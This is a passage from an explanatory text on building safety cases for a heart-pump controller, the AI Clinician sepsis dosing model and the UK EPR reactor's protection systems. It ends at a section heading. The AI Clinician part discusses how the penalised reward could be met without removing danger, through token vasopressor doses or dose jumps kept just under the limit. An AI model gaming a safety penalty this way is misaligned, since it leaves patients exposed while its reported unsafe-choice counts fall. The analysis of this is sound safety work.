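The rotable team used its argument to decide which functions its software needed. Engineers at the University of Virginia went further and used theirs to decide how to write the software, including which programming language and tools to use. Graydon, Knight and Strunk call this approach Assurance Based Development (ABD) in *Assurance Based Development of Critical Systems* (2007). In ABD, a team builds the system and its assurance case together. Before committing to a design choice, the team works out which open claims the choice would support and which new claims it would create.

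Most choices do some of both. A team that buys a component has to show that the supplier's code works instead of showing that its own does. The approach also helps with cost. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, is expensive. According to the summary of the $65,000 grant that funded the research (National Science Foundation, 2007), developers who know what they must show about each component can save such methods for the components that need them.

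### One argument for the product and one for the project

ABD uses two arguments. The fitness argument is an ordinary assurance case, whose main claim is that the product is good enough for its intended use. *Success Arguments Establishing Confidence in Software Development* (Graydon and Knight, 2008) describes the success argument as the developers' reasons for believing that their project will succeed. Success includes finishing on time and within budget. The paper uses an industrial example to show how writing the argument down can reveal flaws in a planned process.

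Suppose the fitness argument requires a proof that the code matches its specification. The success argument then needs a claim that someone on the team can complete this proof before the money runs out. Once the proof exists, the team can drop that claim and use the proof as evidence in the fitness argument. This is presumably why a diagram in Knight (2011), *What Goes Wrong With Software Development And Why?*, shows the success argument shrinking during development and the fitness argument growing.

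Graydon and Knight (2009), in *Software Process Synthesis in Assurance Based Development*, call the choice of development steps "process synthesis". In outline, it works like this:

1. Take a claim in the fitness argument that has no support yet.
2. List the development steps that could support it, such as a programming language, an analysis tool or a kind of test.
3. For each candidate, work out what evidence it would produce and what further claims that evidence would depend on.
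4. Check in the success argument whether the team has the skills, time and money to carry the candidate out.
5. Choose one, update both arguments, and go back to step 1.

### The pump and its controller

The team tried this on LifeFlow, a prototype pump for people whose hearts are too weak to circulate enough blood. It assists the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and its designers intended it to work inside a patient for 10 to 20 years. A magnetic field suspends the spinning impeller that pushes the blood, so it turns without touching the rest of the pump. This reduces damage to blood cells and the risk of clots.

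Permanent magnets alone cannot keep an object floating, as Allaire, Jiang and colleagues (2014) explain in *Magnetic Bearing System for Left Ventricular Assist Artificial Heart Pump*. In the LifeFlow pump, permanent magnets hold the impeller in place lengthwise, but if it moves off centre sideways, they pull it further out. Electromagnets must correct this continually, and software sets the current in their coils. If the software stops, nothing keeps the impeller away from the housing.

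The controller has to update the currents 5,000 times a second, or once every 200 microseconds. At the pump's design speed of about 7,000 revolutions a minute, that is roughly 43 updates per revolution. In each update, the software reads the impeller's position, checks whether a coil has failed, and calculates

*yₖ* = *D* *xₖ* + *E* *uₖ*

*xₖ₊₁* = *A* *xₖ* + *B* *uₖ*

Here *uₖ* is the list of position readings at update *k*, *yₖ* is the list of target coil currents, and *xₖ* is the controller's state, a list of 16 numbers that carries information from earlier readings. The matrices *A*, *B*, *D* and *E* are tables of fixed numbers that set the weight given to each reading and each state value. If a coil fails, the software switches to a different set of matrices.

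The last requirement allows at most one failure in a billion hours of operation. Over 20 years of use, or about 175,000 hours, this limits a patient's risk of a failure to roughly 1 in 5,700.

### Testing alone would take 340,000 years

The 3/*p* rule from the warehouse robot example, applied to hours instead of encounters, shows that demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one pump, or 340 years for a thousand pumps running at once.

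A more realistic test, in which a hundred pumps ran for a year without failing, would support only a claim that the failure rate is at most 3.4 per million hours, about 3,400 times the permitted rate. At that rate, around 45% of pumps would fail within 20 years.

Rushby (2008), in *Assurance Cases and Ultra-High Confidence*, observes that civil aircraft have flown long enough to provide evidence of failure rates close to one in a billion hours for their critical software. But they flew those hours after regulators had approved the software. A new pump has no service record, so its developers need another kind of evidence before the first patient receives it.

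The Virginia team relied mainly on proof. In Healthcare Global's *INTRODUCING*, an undated interview about LifeFlow, Knight called mathematical languages and proofs the best source of assurance for such software. A proof shows that the code meets its specification if certain assumptions hold. It does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how to attach a number like one in a billion to the assumption that people wrote the right specification. The part of the fitness argument that the team published contains no calculated failure rate.

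### New claims with each development step

*Practical Limits on Software Dependability* (Graydon, Knight and Yin, 2010) describes the development process and the finished argument, which has 348 GSN elements. The table lists the main steps with the claims they supported and the new claims they introduced.

| Claim that needed support | Step | New claims |
|---|---|---|
| Every update finishes in time | A fixed, repeating schedule, and a tool that calculates the longest time each task can take | The tool is correct, and people gave it the right limits for every loop |
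| The program stays within its stack memory | A tool that calculates the most memory the program can use | The tool is correct, and the linker script, which lays out the memory, sets the right limit |
| The code does what the specification requires | Code in SPARK Ada, a language designed for proof, and a mathematical proof | The specification matches the requirements, the proof tools are correct, and rounding errors are harmless |
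| The software under the control program is dependable | No operating system and no standard libraries | The team's own start-up code and memory routines work |
| The finished program behaves like its source code | A commercial compiler, then functional and integration tests | The compiler is correct, or the tests would reveal its errors |

Running the software directly on the microcontroller, without an operating system, is the clearest example of a choice that removed some claims from the assurance case and added others. The team no longer needed an operating system with adequate evidence behind it. But it had to write 106 instructions of start-up code in assembly language to prepare the chip for the program, and its proof tools could not check that code. The compiler also expected two standard routines for copying and filling memory. These needed a language feature that SPARK does not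 allow, so the team wrote them in ordinary Ada and relied on inspection and testing for both.

This was probably still a good trade, since people can inspect 106 instructions much more thoroughly than a whole operating system. The team's choice also created missing requirements for start-up code and memory routines, which the program would not otherwise have needed.

The team wrote a formal specification in PVS, a mathematical language with its own proof checker, and annotated each SPARK routine with a statement of what it must do. The SPARK tools proved that the code matches these annotations, and PVS then checked a proof that the annotations together imply the formal specification. The steps before and after this proof are weaker. An informal argument that people inspected connects the specification to the requirements, and the team assumed that the compiler translates the proven code correctly.

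Of the 2,510 lines of SPARK code, 579 perform the control calculations and 114 contain the main program and schedule. Much of the rest communicates with the hardware, and the proof tools were least useful for that code.

### Eleven limits on the evidence

Graydon and colleagues then searched the finished argument for assumptions and for steps where the conclusion could be false even if every supporting claim were true. They traced each of these weak points to a general limit, and found 11 limits in all.

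| Limit | Effect on the pump's argument | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements can be wrong | 336 of the 348 elements assume that they are right | Lay them out so that omissions stand out; show stakeholders a prototype |
| People misunderstand each other | The argument refers to 16 documents written at least partly in ordinary language | Use formal languages where possible; define terms by a systematic method |
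| People misread formal languages | No more authoritative formal document exists for a tool to check the specification against | Train developers; use independent inspectors |
| Inspections miss defects | Seven items rest on inspection, including the start-up code and the loop limits | Narrow, structured inspections that answer specific questions |
| People do not follow procedures exactly | The team could test or analyse the wrong version of the software | Checklists and sign-off sheets |
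| Tools lack evidence of their own correctness | The argument relies on the correct use of 14 tools | Choose tools that have such evidence; plan later steps that would catch a tool's errors |
| Proof tools lack a full model of the hardware | The team could not prove that a loop waiting for a position reading ends | Adapt chip designers' hardware models; combine different kinds of proof tool |
| Some code has to be low-level | The start-up code and two memory routines fall outside the proof | Combine verification methods, including existing ones for assembly code |
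| Computers round numbers | The team had to assume that its number format is precise enough | Include rounding in the proof |
| Testing cannot cover every case | Tests can back up the proof but cannot establish the failure rate | Better tests help, but no known kind can establish such a rate |
| People have to judge the argument | A logical error in it could make the team's confidence misplaced | Structured reviews; lists of common fallacies |

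More time and money would help with the limits caused by immature tools, such as the missing hardware models, but people would still make mistakes and testing would still be incomplete. Graydon and colleagues recommend addressing these last two limits by arranging the work so that one kind of evidence compensates for the weaknesses of another.

The first limit affects almost the whole argument because the team defined fitness as meeting the given requirements. Like any argument with one claim per requirement, theirs could not reveal a missing requirement. For example, the published summary of the requirements covers a failed coil but not a faulty position reading. If the full requirements had the same omission, the team could have proved every line of code correct and still had a controller that steered the impeller by false readings. Only the appeal to integration testing, which means running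 the software with the rest of the device, does not depend on the requirements being right.

A compiler error threatens the pump more directly than an error in the tool that simplifies the code before the proof. An error in that tool would probably make the proof fail, and the team would notice. A compiler error would be introduced after the proof, so only testing could catch it.

The waiting loop is a smaller problem. After the software asks for a position reading, it waits until the hardware signals that the reading is ready. The proof tools have no model of that hardware, so they cannot rule out that the signal never comes. The team relied on inspection and testing here. It could instead have limited the number of times the software checks for the signal. The team could then have proved that the loop ends, but the controller would have needed a new requirement for what to do without a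 fresh reading.

### How much rounding could matter

The proof treats the controller's numbers as exact, within a limited range, but computers round them. The team used single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, and had to assume that this was precise enough.

A simplified controller with only one state value shows why the assumption needs evidence. Suppose each update multiplies the old state by *a*, a number between 0 and 1, and adds a new rounding error of at most *e*. The errors from earlier updates shrink but do not vanish at once, so the total error can reach

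*e* + *ae* + *a*²*e* + … = *e*/(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.99, the total rounding error stays below 100 times a single rounding error. If *a* is 0.9999, the total can reach 10,000 times a single error. A single rounding error in this format is at most about 6 parts in 100 million, so the controller with *a* = 0.9999 could be off by about 0.06%. If *a* is exactly 1, the formula gives no upper limit, and the error could keep growing over the 18 million updates the software makes each hour.

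The real controller has 16 state values that affect each other, and feedback from the impeller's position may correct some of the error. With a suitable tool, the team could have analysed the numbers that determine whether the remaining error matters. Graydon and colleagues knew of a method that includes rounding in the proof, but its users had demonstrated it only on small programs in C, a different language from the pump software's. Knight later listed fixed-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point, as another option. The pump software kept its floating-point arithmetic, so this claim remained an assumption.

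### The tests that the team did not finish

The argument supports the controller's functions with both proof and testing. The team planned tests that meet modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding standard under which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if the software switches tables when coil 1 or coil 2 has failed, the tests must include no failure, a failure of coil 1 only, and a failure of coil 2 only.

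The team ran out of resources and did not complete these tests. Graydon and colleagues openly state that they proceeded as if the tests had been completed with the expected results. This shortcut is tolerable in a study of what an argument can reveal. For a real pump it would leave a serious gap, because testing is needed to catch many problems that the proof misses, including compiler errors, misread requirements, and faults in the hardware and memory routines. In an accurate diagram of the project as it stood, the claim about testing would have a hollow diamond.

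This is also the kind of shortfall that a success argument should expose, since such an argument covers the budget. Either the team did not predict the problem in its success argument, or it foresaw the problem and went ahead.

Even tests with complete MC/DC coverage would have revealed little about rounding, because MC/DC concerns decisions and the control equations consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition. The proof and the tests can also fail together, as the robot's camera and laser scanner can. An independent test team might notice that the programmers had misread a requirement, but if the requirement itself was wrong, both the tests and the proof would confirm the wrong behaviour.

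### Assurance-driven design

*Assurance-driven design in Problem Oriented Engineering* (Hall and Rapanotti, 2009), from the Open University in Britain, develops a similar idea. Designers decide what justification a design step will need before they choose the step. They describe the problem, ask stakeholders to confirm the description, then propose a solution and seek approval for it. Each approved step adds its justification to the assurance argument. If a proposal fails, the designers go back and keep the abandoned branch as a record.

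A team can also continue with a tentative design and justify it later, as long as it records what still needs justifying. In Hall and Rapanotti's main example, a new part-time research degree with over 50 stakeholders, a simple marker on each open approval showed how risky it was to continue without that approval. This is close to the preliminary safety case Kelly describes, but has the advantage of distinguishing risky gaps from harmless ones.

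The two methods differ most in their test for an adequate solution. In assurance-driven design, a solution is adequate when the argument convinces the stakeholders. That makes sense for a degree programme, which cannot start without a committee's approval. It is a weaker test for a heart pump, because a regulator can be wrongly convinced that rounding errors are harmless. ABD partly shares this problem, since people have to judge its fitness argument, but its claims are about the pump, and evidence can contradict them.

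Hall and Rapanotti thought ABD was still too preliminary to compare meaningfully with their own framework. Their evidence has a similar weakness to the Virginia team's, because Rapanotti managed the degree project and the paper's "very encouraging" early evaluation comes from the framework's own designers.

### A pump that nobody finished

The heart pump study is good evidence that engineers can build a detailed argument alongside real code, and that the assumptions in such an argument are easy to find. It is weaker evidence that the argument improved the software. The inventors of ABD ran the study on a single controller, and no second team built the same controller another way. *Practical Limits* reports the process the team chose but not the alternatives it rejected, so a reader can't tell which choices would have been different without ABD. An experienced team might have chosen SPARK,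 proof and a bare microcontroller anyway.

The list of 11 limits came from analyzing the finished argument, not from gaps that stopped the developers partway through. Graydon and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers already knew these limits, singly or in groups. Knight says in his slides that the team had expected many of the doubts but not all of them, which suggests the argument did reveal something new. He does not say which doubts were unexpected.

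A decade later, it was still unclear how, under what circumstances and to what extent safety case methods meet the needs they are supposed to serve. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 review, raises this wider question.

The pump was never used, so its performance could not provide an answer either. Knight told Healthcare Global that the project was on hold because no manufacturer could make the intricate impeller and casing. Allaire and colleagues report that nobody built the complete pump because funds were lacking. They ran the magnetic suspension in a test rig at over 8,000 revolutions a minute, but with a simpler controller and separate position sensors instead of the self-sensing system intended for the pump.

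## An AI system that recommends sepsis treatment

Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of York found a missing requirement for the AI Clinician, a program that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, and changed its training to address it. They had to change the training because software that learns from data, unlike the heart pump's controller, has no specification that engineers can prove the code meets.

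In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little blood. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either leaves blood pressure too low, but excess fluid builds up in the body and excess vasopressor can cause a stroke. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

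### How the AI Clinician learned

Researchers at Imperial published the AI Clinician in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how they trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patient states. For each group, the program recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

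The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the choices that earn the most reward over time. The AI Clinician earned a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a negative one if the patient had died. It could not experiment on patients, so it learned from what doctors had done. In outline, training estimates a score *Q* for giving dose *a* to a patient in state *s*:

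*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r* + *γ* × (best score available in the next state)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, which is zero until the outcome is known. The number *γ*, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. A dose therefore scores well if it tends to lead to states from which patients survive. The program recommends the dose with the highest score.

This reward does not take the doses themselves into account. A reckless dose scores badly only if patients in the records who received it did worse, and doctors rarely give reckless doses. The records can also be misleading, because sicker patients get different treatment for reasons that nobody wrote down.

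### York's method for machine learning

To examine the program's safety, the team used AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe as a set of safety case patterns plus a process for producing the evidence. The patterns are partly completed GSN arguments that a team adapts to its own system. The full process yields 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking. It has six stages, and the team covered only some of them for the AI Clinician:

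| Stage | What a team does | The AI Clinician in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Describe the system, its setting and its hazards | Dosing advice in intensive care; four hazards |
| Safety requirements | State what the learned model must do to control the hazards | Limits on doses in four situations |
| Data management | Show that the data are suitable | Not repeated; the 2018 publication described the data |
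| Model learning | Train a model to meet the requirements | Retraining with a changed reward |
| Verification | Test the model against the requirements | A count of unsafe choices in past records |
| Deployment | Test the model inside the larger system | Left for later |

AMLAS was an imperfect fit. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that it was written for supervised learning, where each training example comes with the right answer. No such answer exists for sepsis doses, so the team could not require the program to be right, but it could require the program to avoid doses that almost any specialist would call dangerous.

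The 2018 version lacked that requirement. While applying AMLAS, Yan Jia of York noticed that no hard-coded rule stopped the program from making obviously dangerous choices, as two of the Imperial researchers recount in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022). The program was still a proof of concept, and no hospital was using it.

### Four hazards become four tests

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team's clinicians next defined four hazards by considering how a doctor could give far too little or far too much of each treatment. Each hazard needed numerical limits so that a computer could test for it in a patient record. The team then searched 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records.

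| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe choice | Unsafe choices by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure left untreated | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B. High pressure pushed higher | Mean pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C. Low fluid volume left untreated | Mean pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
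| D. Fluid overload made worse | Mean pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation. Festor and colleagues call it a poor proxy, but the data contained nothing better. They also list hazards they had not yet turned into tests, such as giving a large dose of fluid to a patient with heart failure.

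The doctors' figures should not be read as error rates, because the records often lack the reason that would show an "unsafe" choice was sensible. Over half the choices under hazard A count as unsafe, but they tended to involve patients with less organ failure, whose doctors may have reasonably tolerated a low reading. Some patients were probably dying and no longer being actively treated, although the team had tried to exclude such cases. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after certain brain haemorrhages.

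The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than doctors in all four situations. The difference was statistically significant for A, B and D but not for C, which had only 661 data points. Because there is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison with a range of cut-offs. The significance test treats the data points as independent, but one patient can contribute many of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the test indicates.

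### The changed reward

Of the possible responses to a gap in an argument, the team chose to add a requirement and change the design. It subtracted points during training whenever a dose met one of the four unsafe conditions:

new reward = old reward − 30 for each unsafe choice

The researchers found by trial and error that 30 was the amount needed to change the program's recommendations. They then trained a new model and counted again.

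| Who chose the dose | Unsafe choices | Share of all data points | Compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 6.6% fewer |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 11.9% fewer |

The main result is a 12% reduction in unsafe treatment decisions compared with doctors, but the original model had already achieved more than half of that reduction before the safety work began. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original model's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or 5.7%.

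The doctors' counts for the four hazards add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than their reported total. The difference could come from choices that meet two conditions at once or from a mistyped digit. With the higher total, the retrained model's reduction would be about 16%.

### Why most of the unsafe advice remained

Jia had noticed that the program lacked hard rules, and the team responded by adding a penalty, which is a softer constraint. Zhao (2026) warns in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimised system can violate them to gain reward elsewhere.

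That could happen because the program gives every patient in a group the same recommendation. Suppose a tenth of the patients in one group have a mean pressure below 55. The penalty for recommending no treatment to the group then averages 30 × 0.1 = 3 points. If no treatment would otherwise score 5 points more than the next best option, it still scores 2 points more after the penalty. The program therefore recommends it to everyone in the group, including the tenth for whom it is dangerous. A large enough penalty would change this recommendation, but it would also change the advice for the other nine-tenths, who may not need the drug.

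A program can also meet a condition without removing the danger behind it. Hazard A covers patients who get no vasopressor and almost no fluid, so even the smallest dose of vasopressor avoids the penalty, whether or not it is enough to help. The retrained model recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Festor and colleagues think it was probably correcting untreated low blood pressure. They may be right, but the count of unsafe choices would also fall if the doses were too small to work.

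A separate check between the program and the doctor would be stricter. It could read the patient's actual blood pressure, compare the recommended dose with the four conditions, and withhold any recommendation that met one of them, so the count of unsafe recommendations would be zero by construction. The check would also withhold some sensible recommendations, such as a high dose for a patient with a brain haemorrhage, but the doctor could still prescribe that dose. The team would need to add a claim that the check receives correct readings.

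### Sudden changes of dose

Each of the four conditions applies to one choice at a time. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) analysed the hazards of another program for the same treatment and found a danger that can be seen only by comparing two choices. They started from a diagram of how doctors and nurses would use the program. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers then examined the delivery of vasopressors using the guide words omission, commission, early, late and incorrect.

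The team used the word "incorrect" to ask about the wrong drug, the wrong dose and a sudden change between consecutive doses. Such a change can be dangerous even when each dose is acceptable alone. The body clears norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp rise can disturb the heart's rhythm. The team traced 19 possible causes, from a kinked tube to a doctor who accepts bad advice too readily. Five concerned the program's design and training.

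The analysis added a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose be close to clinicians' practice. Jia and colleagues checked an existing model against this requirement, using the records of 2,160 patients kept out of training. They counted a change of more than 0.75 µg per kg per minute as sudden. Doctors had made at least one such change for 60 patients (3%), while the model recommended at least one for 756 (35%).

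The team then made two changes. It gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose, and it added a term to the cost function, the quantity that training tries to make small:

*λ* × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The term is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows beyond that, and *λ* sets its weight. After retraining, 170 patients (8%) had a sudden change, 77.5% fewer than with the original model.

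This is a much larger improvement than the AI Clinician's, and Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. But 8% is nearly three times the doctors' 3%, and the requirement does not define "close". Kelly's first step, stating a claim so that it can be true or false, would have required the team to choose a number before seeing the result.

The model has five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between the lowest and highest levels exceeds the limit of 0.75 and counts as sudden. Going from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, which is nearly as abrupt, but neither the test nor the penalty covers it. Counting these near misses would show whether the retrained model had become smoother or whether its jumps had merely moved to just below the limit.

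Jia and colleagues drew their safety case in GSN and marked the unfinished parts with hollow diamonds. The claims about intravenous fluids and about the other vasopressor hazards are all undeveloped. The diagram shows these gaps clearly, but the missing requirement came from the hazard analysis, which the team would have needed even without the diagram. The diagram added the links between that requirement and the design changes and test results that support it.

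### What past records cannot settle

The researchers could add a missing constraint themselves. But they could not obtain evidence that patients do better when doctors follow the program's advice, because all the tests used records of patients whose doctors had not used the program.

Festor and colleagues estimated each policy's value, meaning the average total reward if doctors followed its recommendations. The estimates were 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. Only the retrained model's reward included penalties, so its score had to fall somewhat. Scoring both models on survival alone would have shown whether the safety changes led to more deaths.

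The estimates are also suspiciously high. If survival scores 100 points and death scores -100, then 99.5 means that almost every patient survives. That scoring would explain why the highest value is just below 100. Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to save almost every patient with sepsis.

These estimates can be wrong because they rely on patients who received the doses the program would have chosen. Suppose the doctor and the program agree on half of all decisions, and a stay involves 15 decisions. The chance that they agree throughout is 0.5¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000, and the AI Clinician's original training data covered only 17,083 patients. Statistical methods can give some weight to partial agreement, but the result may still depend on a few patients. Zhao recommends reporting how many patients effectively support such an estimate and using at least two kinds of estimate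 where possible.

More records of the same kind would not solve every problem. Matthieu Komorowski, who helped create the AI Clinician, describes two that would remain in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (2026), written with Rincon and colleagues. They point out that past outcomes partly reflect earlier decisions to stop treatment, and that current models cannot distinguish reversible sepsis from sepsis at the natural end of life.

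### Bedside evidence since 2022

Imperial's researchers planned to close this gap in steps. In XP1, they would run the AI Clinician in two British hospital trusts without showing its advice to the doctors on duty, according to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*. An ethics committee gave XP1 a favourable opinion in January 2022. The follow-up, XP2, would put the program at the bedside in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes XP1 as already done and lists 64 planned participants for XP2. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but the copy of its registry entry in *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), last updated in February 2023, lists its status as unknown. Neither study appears to have published results.

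XP2 would not have tested for a benefit to patients anyway. Its purpose was to find out whether the program could run in real time in working intensive-care units, in preparation for a large randomised trial that would look for better outcomes. A standard approximation for the size of such a trial, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

patients per group ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

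where *p* is the average death rate and *d* is the difference to detect. To detect a fall in deaths from 40% to 35%, the trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group.

The team has tested how doctors respond to unsafe advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen of AI recommendations. Each doctor saw six patients and chose doses before and after seeing the advice. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's help are counted. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

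This supports a claim that doctors catch most extreme errors, but the study's conditions made those errors easier to catch. The doctors were under no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the program prospectively. The researchers invented all the recommendations, so the study provides no evidence about the AI Clinician's own advice.

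Subtler errors may be harder to catch. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on the original doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. In an experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians, those who saw its simple recommendations for six complex decisions chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

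Evidence from real patients was still scarce across the field in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review published that year, found that most evidence on AI for sepsis treatment was retrospective. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) counts only 86 randomised evaluations of machine-learning systems in real clinical settings published up to 2024, across all of medicine. Jia and colleagues do cite one such trial, in which a program that predicts severe sepsis shortened hospital stays and reduced deaths.

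Imperial's researchers have begun working with a Californian hospital to train a version for children, according to Rosetrees' *New AI-based system to help treat paediatric patients in intensive care* (2025). Normal blood pressure in children changes with age, so the limits of 55 and 95 will not apply, and the clinicians will have to redefine the hazards.

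## The control systems of the UK EPR nuclear reactor

The AI Clinician's developers could meet a new requirement by training another model. A nuclear power station is much harder to change once it is built, so British regulators examine the safety case for a new type of reactor before construction starts, in a process called Generic Design Assessment (GDA). The UK EPR, a pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed for Hinkley Point in Somerset, was the first reactor to receive full acceptance from the nuclear safety regulator.

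### How Generic Design Assessment works

The nuclear safety regulator and the Environment Agency set up Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in 2007. The safety regulator was then a directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011; "ONR" here refers to both. In GDA, the regulators assess a reactor design independently of any particular site. A company that wants to build the reactor also needs a site licence and separate permission to pour the first concrete that matters to nuclear safety.

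The UK EPR entered Step 1 of the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) in July 2007. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) describes how inspectors then examined the designers' claims in Step 2, their arguments in Step 3 and their evidence in Step 4. This order lets an inspector object to a claim as unsupportable before the designers spend years trying to support it.

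Inspectors can't read everything, so they take samples. Even so, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the GDA Issue close-out assessment* (2012) reports over 4,000 documents examined, over 1,630 formal technical questions and around 600 technical meetings for this one design. EDF and AREVA paid about £32 million for the work.

At the end of Step 4, ONR divides the remaining gaps by when they must be closed. A "GDA Issue" is significant but resolvable, and it blocks final acceptance. An "Assessment Finding" also matters to safety, but ONR doesn't consider it critical to the decision to start building. The future site licensee must address it during detailed design, purchasing, construction or commissioning. Control-system findings have deadlines, such as before the equipment reaches the site, fuel is loaded or the reactor raises power.

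### A claim of one failure in a billion

A reactor's control systems run it under normal conditions, and its protection systems act when something goes wrong, for example by shutting the reactor down or starting emergency feedwater pumps. In the original UK EPR design, the main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS. A second platform, Siemens's SPPA-T2000, provided backup protection and ran most of the plant's ordinary controls.

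Engineers rate a protection system by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. EDF and AREVA's risk analysis assumed 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) for Teleperm XS and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for SPPA-T2000. In April 2009 the regulator objected to both figures in a letter, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), and warned that the problem could prevent the reactor from passing GDA. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit such claims to 10⁻⁴. The Teleperm XS figure went beyond that limit. The SPPA-T2000 figure was at the limit for Class 1, the highest safety class, although SPPA-T2000 was only a Class 2 and 3 platform and, as far as the regulator knew, its developers had not followed the nuclear standards for protection systems.

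Together, the two figures amounted to a claim by EDF and AREVA that two computer-based systems would achieve 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion demands. Sizewell B, an existing British power station, combined a computerised system with one built from hardware logic, and its claim for the most frequent faults was 10⁻⁷, a failure probability a hundred times higher.

These two systems also had many connections, and the same company had originally developed both. Systems of a lower safety class could send signals into the main protection system, whereas British practice normally allows online communication only in the other direction. The operators had no Class 1 displays or manual controls to fall back on.

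### What a shared fault does to the arithmetic

As with the warehouse robot's camera and scanner, multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is correct only if the second system is no more likely to fail when the first has failed.

Suppose that a shared fault, such as a defect in a chip that both platforms use, disables both on one demand in a million, and that all their other failures are independent. Call the first system's failure probability *a*, the second's *b* and the shared fault's *c*. Then, very nearly,

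P(both fail) = *c* + (*a* − *c*)(*b* − *c*)

= 10⁻⁶ + (9 × 10⁻⁶)(9.9 × 10⁻⁵)

≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

Each system still meets its own claim, but the pair's probability of failure is about 1,000 times the simple product. Almost all of these joint failures come from the shared fault, so improving the separate parts would hardly help. To keep joint failures from shared faults below one in a billion demands, the designers would have to show that shared faults cause fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the main system's failures. By the 3/*p* rule, a direct test would take three billion demands without a joint failure. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue that the systems are independent, by showing that they have different components, different development tools and no connections that could carry a fault from one to the other.

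The GSN standard advises weakening a claim that lacks enough evidence. EDF and AREVA had already calculated that weaker, more credible figures for the two platforms would raise the plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels, ONR's benchmark for the most risk a new plant should pose. The designers couldn't support the strong claim, and the safety case didn't work with a weaker one, so the plant needed something the design lacked. The regulator suggested a hardware-based backup protection system, like the one planned for the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland.

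### A backup without a computer

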